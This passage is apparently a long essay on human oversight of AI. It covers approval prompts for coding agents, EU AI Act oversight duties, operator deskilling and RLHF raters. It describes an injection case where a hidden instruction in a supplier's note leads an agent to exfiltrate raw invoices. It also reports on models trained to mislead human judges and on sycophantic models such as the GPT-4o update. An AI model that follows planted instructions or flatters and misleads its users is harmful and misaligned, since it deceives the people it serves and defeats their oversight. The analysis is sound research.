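Anthropic measured what its users do and stopped relying on them to approve most commands, which is a fairly pure case of nonideal design. Judging by the published numbers, the change looks right for typical users. Anthropic wrote in March that the change is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and that the check can't simply replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

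In August Anthropic still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice again depends on an attentive approver, in the cases where mistakes do the most harm. It may be reasonable to expect a developer to pay attention to one important change, since that is very different from clicking through the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. But the tester study did not measure how well people review a single important change, and a company that relies on such reviews should test them separately.

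A similar difficulty arises when the check repeatedly blocks the agent. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The user then has to take over in an unusual case, perhaps after hours of not following the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are to step in. If the agent defers to the user at this point, its safety depends on a decision the user may be poorly prepared to make.

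A better check may also lead people to use agents more. Anthropic presents the longer stretches of unattended work as an advantage of the new default. At the rates from the tester study, the measured reviewer lets through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the check does. If users with the check let their agents take more than eight times as many actions, and the same share of those actions were dangerous, more dangerous commands would run than before, even though each piece of work would still be safer than under manual approval.

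### Support for the person's attention

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not give up on the human overseer so quickly. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing down the attention, judgement and skill that oversight needs. Current products leave users to cope with this alone. The researchers propose that developers and employers treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities.

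Some of the proposals change the tool's interface. A tool could have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or ask them what assumption their approval rests on. Other proposals change the workplace, with enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and rules that keep people from approving work they benefit from. A freelance developer who is paid by the job has nobody to rotate with and benefits from every approval, so the workplace proposals mostly suit larger organizations.

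The paper bases its proposals on research into automation in aviation, medicine and other fields, and doesn't test them on coding agents. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) did test a redesigned prompt in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which focuses on requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so someone who read every word of a conventional prompt would have no reason to refuse.

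The experiment had 80 volunteers in four groups, and each group saw a different prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that violated the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
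| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the same facts around their combined effect seemed to help further, but each group had only 20 people, so there may be no real difference between the last two prompts. People with the best prompt still approved about a quarter of the violations.

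Half of the requests in this experiment were violations, so participants had good reason to look closely, unlike someone who meets one dangerous command in a thousand. This may partly explain why participants refused 45% of the violations even with the plainest prompt, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the planted commands, though the tasks also differed.

Careful review also takes time. At 33 seconds each, 10,000 prompts would take about 92 hours. If prompts appeared only for irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of the total, as Anthropic estimates, there would be 80 of them. Reviewing those would take about 44 minutes, which a developer might actually do. The design would still need software to recognize irreversible actions, and the developer would not be prompted about any it missed.

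Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among real requests to see whether the overseer notices, as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake threats. A missed error could trigger a break or a change of task. A company could then measure how often its own staff catch errors in its own systems, instead of relying on the rate for Anthropic's testers. Having planted errors to find might also keep people looking. But managers could use the results to judge employees, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. People may also learn to recognize the planted errors and look only for those.

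Mitchell and colleagues consider several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper's reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. Anthropic's data suggest that users do adapt, but partly by approving more actions automatically. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but reply that people need attention to use them, and that no display can fix a work schedule that exhausts reviewers.

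The last objection is that well-aligned agents will make such oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown this, and that careless approval could make agents worse. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's careless click counts as a success. The agent may then learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, whether or not the work is sound.

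## Laws that require a human overseer

Anthropic could make an automated check the default because no law required its users to approve each command. Banks, employers and public authorities will have less freedom. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee every AI system it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. American policymakers are moving in the same direction. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in rules for government AI.

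### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that sells credit-scoring software is a provider, and a bank that uses it is a deployer.

The provider's duty comes first. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. The aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the risks from foreseeable misuse. A provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

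- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of possible automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces in camera footage, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Two officers comparing the same blurred image with the same photograph will probably make some of the same mistakes. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities where the double check is considered disproportionate under that law, although a wrong match by these authorities can lead to an arrest.

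Deployers have duties of their own, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. But they can still organize their own resources, and the article doesn't limit how many cases one overseer handles.

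None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery is 2 August 2028, according to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

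A company won't be able to avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission says that human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain that guidelines on how to meet the requirements are still to come.

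### Awareness or effect

The EU's legislators named automation bias in Article 14 of the AI Act, acknowledging that overseers may fail. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. But the article requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the bias. It doesn't specify how many errors they have to catch or require anyone to count how many they do.

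A provider could therefore try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual that tells overseers not to trust the system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk of this. The paragraph would be another notice telling people to check the answer, and the evidence that such notices work is poor.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading of Article 14. Because the article requires oversight to be effective, they think a provider must find out whether its measures work, and that overreliance by the overseers could be evidence of a breach. This reading fits the text well, although the courts have not yet ruled on it. It would make someone responsible for overseers' lack of diligence, which Article 14 would otherwise only mention.

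It is also hard to decide whom to hold responsible. Article 14 puts the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, who controls the display and the instructions. But tiredness, workload and training also affect how much people rely on a machine, and the deployer largely controls these. A provider may design an excellent screen for loan officers, but a bank may then give each officer 200 applications a day. Laux and Ruschemeier would read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers must also deal with the causes they control, though the text only allows this reading and doesn't state it.

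Proving a breach would be hard. Careful people make mistakes too, so a single wrong decision can't show that the overseer relied too much on the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the logs for signs of inattention. For example, if an officer approved 40 recommendations in ten minutes, an expert could say whether an average of 15 seconds was enough time to read each file.

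Sometimes people don't agree on what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier use the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. If the system selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 75%, which is below the provider's own standard. An overseer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law relies less on such ratios than on context. When there is no agreed right answer, an inspector can't calculate what share of these errors the overseer catches.

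A strict rule against overreliance could also lead providers to design systems that encourage people to override good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have chosen to tolerate some human error to keep power away from machines, but such errors still harm people, such as an applicant who loses a job.

Technical standards may settle some of this. A draft European standard on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Laux and Ruschemeier want such standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that the requirements can change with the evidence.

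### Green's argument against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and finds two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. Second, the policies appear to offer protection that they cannot provide, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms.

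A Wisconsin case shows how the promise of a human overseer can make a system acceptable. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The company that sold the program kept its workings secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using such scores, provided that judges did not treat the scores as decisive and that a written warning listed the program's limitations. The court relied on judges to correct for faults in a program they couldn't inspect.

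When human oversight fails, the overseer may get all the blame. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to security footage. The police chief blamed the investigators' sloppy work. They had done too little to check the match, but the department had chosen to use software that made such checks essential. Green argues that oversight rules encourage this shift of responsibility from the agencies and companies behind a system to the people who operate it.

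Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would not remove people from decisions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review this case and decide whether to approve it. The agency would therefore bear the burden of proof before anyone was harmed.

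### Professionals with an algorithm's advice

Green's claim that people can't do the task is empirical, and researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science adviser, have tested part of it. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

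The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, and each also received money from a lender and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI systems that predicted who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version used neither.

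The professionals then chose between two applicants 12 times, seeing each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 from the generic one. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or paid back more money.

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared. With the generic AI, they were biased against women instead, and applicants from Italy were also disadvantaged. A person made every decision, but the discriminatory advice still changed who got the job or the loan.

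*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment, reports that the professionals with the generic AI were warned in advance that it used gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They still followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. This warning was more specific than the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 requires, since it described the system's actual fault.

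Yet even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. People overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. A law that warns overseers only about relying too much on AI could make this worse.

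In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they generally saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. The payments created a similar conflict, because most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, whether or not it was fair. Even a fully attentive overseer can fail to protect applicants when doing so conflicts with the employer's interests, and more training in spotting errors would not change that.

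The experiment has limits as a test of Article 14. Nobody asked the participants to look for discrimination, and they had only a table of six characteristics against which to check each recommendation. They earned an average of about €6 in human resources and €4.40 in banking, far less than is at stake in a real decision. Trained overseers whose job was to prevent discrimination might do better, but testing that would require a separate experiment.

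Police officers have overseen an algorithm in real operations. In 2019, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex reported on six trials in which London's Metropolitan Police scanned crowds with live face recognition. Officers looked at each match before deciding whether to stop the person. Of the 42 matches the researchers could assess, officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to act on 26. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. The system had matched 14 of those 22 wrongly.

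If all 16 dismissals were correct, the officers caught 16 of 30 false matches, or 53%. This is the most favourable assumption, and nobody checked the identities of the people the officers let pass. The review spared some innocent people a police stop, but most of the people the officers stopped had still been wrongly matched to someone on the list.

### What defenders of oversight reply

One reply to Green is that catching errors is only part of the overseer's job. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as preventing discrimination. A person can listen to an applicant who lost their income through illness, and can be made to explain a refusal. The German research institute HIIG argues that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous credit cases.

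These are good reasons to have a person involved, but they aren't evidence that the system is safe. An official may be excellent at hearing appeals but poor at noticing errors in 300 routine files. An agency could assign appeals to the official and check the files another way.

Laux and Ruschemeier think oversight can be repaired and look to more research for effective safeguards. Green would also accept oversight backed by evidence. In the meantime, the AI Act lets a provider put a system on the market with oversight measures that nobody has tested on overseers, whereas Green would make the agency wait for the evidence.

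Such evidence need not be very expensive. Suppose an agency claims that its reviewers catch at least 90% of wrong recommendations. It could plant n invented files with known errors among the real ones, without telling reviewers which they are. If the reviewers' true catch rate were c, and each catch were independent of the others, they would catch every planted error with probability

**cⁿ**

With c = 0.9, this falls below 5% once n reaches 29. So if reviewers catch all 29, the agency has reasonable evidence for its claim. To support a claim of 99%, reviewers would have to catch 299 out of 299. The test would have to include subtle errors as well as crude ones, and it would not help where people disagree about the right answer. The agency would also have to repeat the test, because its reviewers may get worse.

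### Bainbridge's irony and the loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge explained why human overseers might be ineffective. Engineers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that same operator, now out of practice, to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

People are bad at keeping watch. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert the operator, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If engineers chose a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it's unclear how the operator could tell when a decision is wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest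 investment in training their operators.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies this argument to the AI Act. It argues that the Act's rules on oversight and AI literacy largely assume a stable relationship between human competence and what machines can do. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI, for instance, may lose the ability to notice a missing clause that they had developed by drafting contracts themselves. The article gives no measurements of such a loss.

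The best-known measurement comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the date of each examination then determined whether they used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the system with those done without AI in the three months after.

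Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they had begun using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a drop of about a fifth. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill, because other things changed between the two periods it compared. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Some of the decline may come from the workload or from differences between the patients. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have come to expect the marks on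 the screen and searched less actively without them, a habit they could perhaps reverse quickly.

For a law on oversight, the possibility that doctors' skills decline matters more than the cause. If a hospital measured its doctors' catch rate before it introduced the AI, that figure may be too high a few months later. The World Economic Forum's article proposes regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand, and a legal requirement for a demonstrated ability to override the system. A colonoscopy centre could schedule some examinations without AI and track how many adenomas its doctors find. But if the AI helps doctors find more, patients examined without it are more likely to have an adenoma missed, so practising on recorded cases may be better where it works as well.

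### Cars that watch the driver

Regulators of partly automated cars have gone further than the AI Act and require the car to monitor its overseer, the driver. These cars steer, brake and keep their distance by themselves, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

Manufacturers at first relied mainly on instructions and steering wheel sensors to keep drivers attentive. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a road in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, concluded that steering wheel sensors were a poor way to tell whether a driver was paying attention, and recommended that manufacturers develop better methods.

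Newer systems point a camera at the driver's face. Software estimates where the driver is looking and whether their eyes are open, and starts a timer when they look away. If they don't look back in time, the car gives increasingly insistent warnings. Some cars eventually slow down and stop, or prevent the driver from turning the automation back on.

The EU now requires new cars, whether or not they are partly automated, to have a distraction warning. Above 50 km/h, the warning must respond when the driver has looked down, for example at a phone, for about three and a half seconds. The same legislature requires loan officers themselves to remain aware of automation bias.

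There is some evidence that cameras monitor drivers better than steering sensors do. In road tests by the American Automobile Association in 2022, camera-based systems detected distracted drivers sooner, although testers could fool both kinds of system. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, gave 11 of 14 partly automated systems its lowest grade for safeguards.

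Drivers also adapt to the warnings. The institute followed 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month and found that they learned to respond just in time to keep a warning from escalating. The number of escalated warnings fell by more than half, but the drivers still looked away and did other things. The study was small, and the car relied mainly on its steering wheel sensor, but a driver can also avoid a camera's warnings by looking at the road while thinking about something else.

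American regulators have had trouble making a fix work. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more warnings, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. Four months later, the agency began investigating whether the recall had been adequate, because cars with the update had also crashed. It is still uncertain whether camera monitoring prevents many crashes, partly because cars with it also differ in other ways.

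Still, a rule that measures attention has an advantage over one that only requires it, because the system can respond when attention is missing. A lending system could pause if an officer approved files faster than anyone could read them. This check would have the same problem as the car, since an officer who has to spend a minute on each file can let the minute pass without reading. Planted errors are a better measure, because the officer has to find them.

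### Moving the burden to builders and deployers

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the immediate cause was the operator's inattention, but it also criticized Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

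The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that users of AI agents are heading for the same position. Companies give these users pause buttons and approval prompts, then treat the users as the safety mechanism.

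Passi and Singh argue that intervening is the last part of oversight and depends on three others. Overseers must know what the system can do and how it fails, be able to observe what it's doing, and have enough control to direct it. A stop button meets Article 14's requirement that people be able to halt a system, but it is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it.

Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory includes an example of how hard this can be. Researchers asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used one fly's data to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers noticed the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps. An overseer who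 checked only the result would have approved it, and the same method could have given a badly wrong answer with other flies.

Checking every step is often impractical. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading the messages at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, probably longer than looking up the answer.

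For these reasons, Passi and Singh want builders to make the agent's work easier to inspect. A user could click on part of a result to see the steps that led to it. Builders should also explain what each control does and show the few signs that matter for a given task instead of everything the agent did. In the laboratory, for example, a simple graph of a fly's left and right legs showed whether they alternated, as they do when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

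Before buying an agent, organizations should secure the right to inspect its logs. They should decide in advance what counts as an incident and who can stop the system, give overseers time, training and authority, and count oversight as part of their workload. This goes beyond Article 26, which requires "necessary support" but largely lets the deployer decide how much. Passi and Singh studied mainly one scientific setting and did not test whether their proposals help overseers catch more problems, so a regulator would need more evidence before making the proposals compulsory.

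The proposals would also cost money. Suppose a bank's AI makes 480 recommendations a day, 20 of them wrong, and that reviewers catch 90% of the errors when they review 10 an hour but 60% when they review 30. In an eight-hour day, the bank needs six reviewers at the slower pace, who miss two errors, or two reviewers at the faster pace, who miss eight. These figures are invented, but a bank could measure its own, and a regulator could then require it to hire enough reviewers to achieve the catch rate it claims. Without such a requirement, the bank can save four salaries, and the two remaining reviewers are likely to get the blame for the six extra errors they miss.

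## Training models on people's ratings

Developers train models towards the answers that people rate higher. A rater who prefers a wrong answer can therefore affect everyone who later uses the model, whereas a loan officer who accepts a wrong recommendation harms one applicant. Some raters are paid workers who compare answers for a developer, and others are users who click a thumbs-up button. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can use ratings from both groups, and it relies on a higher rating usually marking a better answer.

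### From comparisons to rewards

In RLHF, raters pick the better of two answers, A and B, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives every answer a number, and the usual formula for turning these numbers into predictions is the Bradley-Terry model:

**probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))**

Two answers with equal rewards should each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 should win 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 should win 88%. Conversely, if raters prefer one answer to another in 80% of comparisons, the gap in reward is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39.

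Developers then use these rewards to train the main model, with a penalty that keeps it from moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized version of this step, in which

**new odds of A against B = old odds × exp(β × (reward of A − reward of B))**

The odds are how often the model gives A relative to B, and β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards.

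### Slips and shared biases

Suppose every rater knows which of two answers is right but clicks the wrong button 20% of the time. The right answer then wins about 80% of comparisons. The measured share will typically be off by about 4 percentage points with 100 comparisons, and by less than half a point with 10,000. The wrong clicks shrink the gap in reward between the two answers, but the right answer still gets the higher reward as long as people click the wrong button less than half of the time.

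More data doesn't help with a bias that raters share, because it only measures the bias more precisely. Suppose that a wrong but polished answer competes with a right but plain one. Raters who check always choose the right answer, and the rest choose the polished one 70% of the time. If a share c of raters check, training favours the wrong answer whenever

**0.7 × (1 − c) > 0.5**

which is true when fewer than about 29% of raters check.

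When raters prefer one answer by a small margin, training can make the model give that answer far more often than the other. If 20% of raters check, the polished but wrong answer wins 56% of comparisons. If the model originally gave the two answers equally often and β is 10, it will give the wrong answer 92% of the time after training. If 40% of raters check, the wrong answer wins only 42% of comparisons, and the same training reduces it to about 4% of the model's answers.

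In one respect, RLHF needs less careful checking than an approval prompt does. A user who catches 40% of dangerous commands still lets most of them through, but if raters catch 40% of polished errors, that is enough to train this model in the right direction. Even if every rater who didn't check chose the polished answer, most raters would reject it as long as more than half checked. But when too few check, they are outvoted, and the model repeats the error to all its users.

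The share of raters who check will also vary with the question. Most raters can verify a simple sum, but few can verify a claim about tax law, so the same training may make a model more accurate about arithmetic and less accurate about tax. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people rejected only about 20% of a chatbot's wrong answers. Comparing two answers side by side, which they weren't doing, should make errors easier to notice, but the figure suggests that a threshold of 29% isn't trivial to reach.

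### The pull towards agreement

Raters can prefer a response because it agrees with the user, just as they can prefer one because it is polished. To measure sycophancy, researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a false belief, such as "I think the answer is X" where X is wrong. If the model answers correctly without the belief and wrongly with it, ignorance can't explain the error. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* uses this method.

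Shapira and colleagues work out when ratings produce this behaviour. They consider pairs of answers in which one agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the average is positive, the reward model will favour agreement, and training will make the main model more sycophantic, at least if the training is mild.

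The average depends on how strongly raters prefer an answer, as well as how often. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 10% do in the tenth, where the error is blatant. In log-odds, the nine small majorities add up to 1.81 and the tenth pair contributes −2.20, so the average reward is higher for correction.

These proofs assume unlimited comparisons and perfect training, a generous idealization that removes random errors and leaves only the bias. The results may not carry over exactly to real training, so Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. For each prompt that contained a false belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest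 reward, sycophancy rose on these prompts and fell on the others. RLHF therefore discouraged sycophancy on most prompts, but the exceptions are too common to ignore.

When raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user, they may think it is kinder, or they may share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared false beliefs make sycophancy worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as users do when they click thumbs-up. Having someone else rate the answers might help, but the researchers haven't tested this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends similar reasoning to biases caused by the rater's state, which could affect independent raters too.

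### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings makes errors harder to catch. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. All earned more for correct judgements.

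RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved the models' work more often and accepted many more of the wrong answers.

| Task | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
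| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the judges' catch rate fell from 59% to 35%, although they spent as much time as before. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests the students wrote.

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll raise serious doubts about this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They report that the reward models for the questions were never given the passages, and that the main model was given passages cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The main model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

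The three researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer main model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human judges or rerun the other two settings. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they object that this experiment provides little evidence about how often that happens in ordinary RLHF.

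The two sets of results are compatible. When the reward model did not have the passage, it resembled a group of raters who cannot check what they are rating. Nothing in the reward depended on the truth, and training made the model more persuasive. When the reward model had the passage to check against, it resembled a group in which many raters can check, and training made the model more accurate. Real raters can be in either position. Someone who rates a summary of a 200-page report, for example, has seldom read the report.

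### The flattering GPT-4o

ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use, provides a clearer case. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

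The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to OpenAI's reward signals. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account shows how much each change contributed.

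OpenAI had tested the update before release. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, but some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

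OpenAI used user approval to help train the model, and then as part of its evidence that the training had worked. This was a weak check, because user approval would miss the same errors in testing that it had missed in training. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when users like the model.

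### High ratings for harmful conversations

Training on people's ratings won't discourage flattery if people like it, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that they do. They first compared 11 models with people, and the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. When a Reddit forum's community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

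The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one less inclined to agree. Those who talked to the flattering model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They still trusted it more and rated its answers higher, by about 9% according to a 2025 preprint of the study. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that flattery affects even users who recognize it.

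People may also favour pleasant AI systems when accuracy isn't the issue. In *Human–AI collaboration*, participants based their choice of AI partner more on their impressions of each one than on how well they or the AI had performed. Their pay didn't depend on performance in that experiment, so they had little reason to choose the better partner.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined a sample of 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used another model to search for signs that the user might come to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values. Severe risk of false beliefs was the most common of the three severe risks, and it appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

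A second sample contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when the user had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, such as by sending a partner a message Claude had written. These users often said they regretted it.

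Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may not be typical. *When AI Colludes* interprets the ratings cautiously, as evidence that users reward some potentially distorting conversations but not as proof that those conversations misled them. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference, such as requests for Claude to make a moral judgement on the user's behalf. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers neither increased nor reduced such deference by much, although one would expect an increase from the users' clicks.

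### Five bottlenecks

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026) that alignment training depends on human judgement at every stage, and that researchers have studied this judgement too little. They name five bottlenecks:

- Biased and context-sensitive judgement. In a related workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris and others list examples from psychology. An irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer, a number seen earlier can skew an estimate, and people often stop looking once they find something acceptable.
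- Plural and contested values. Two careful raters may disagree about the best answer to a question on assisted dying, and a single reward score hides the disagreement.
- Limited attention and throughput. A person can read only so many answers a day, while a model can produce millions.
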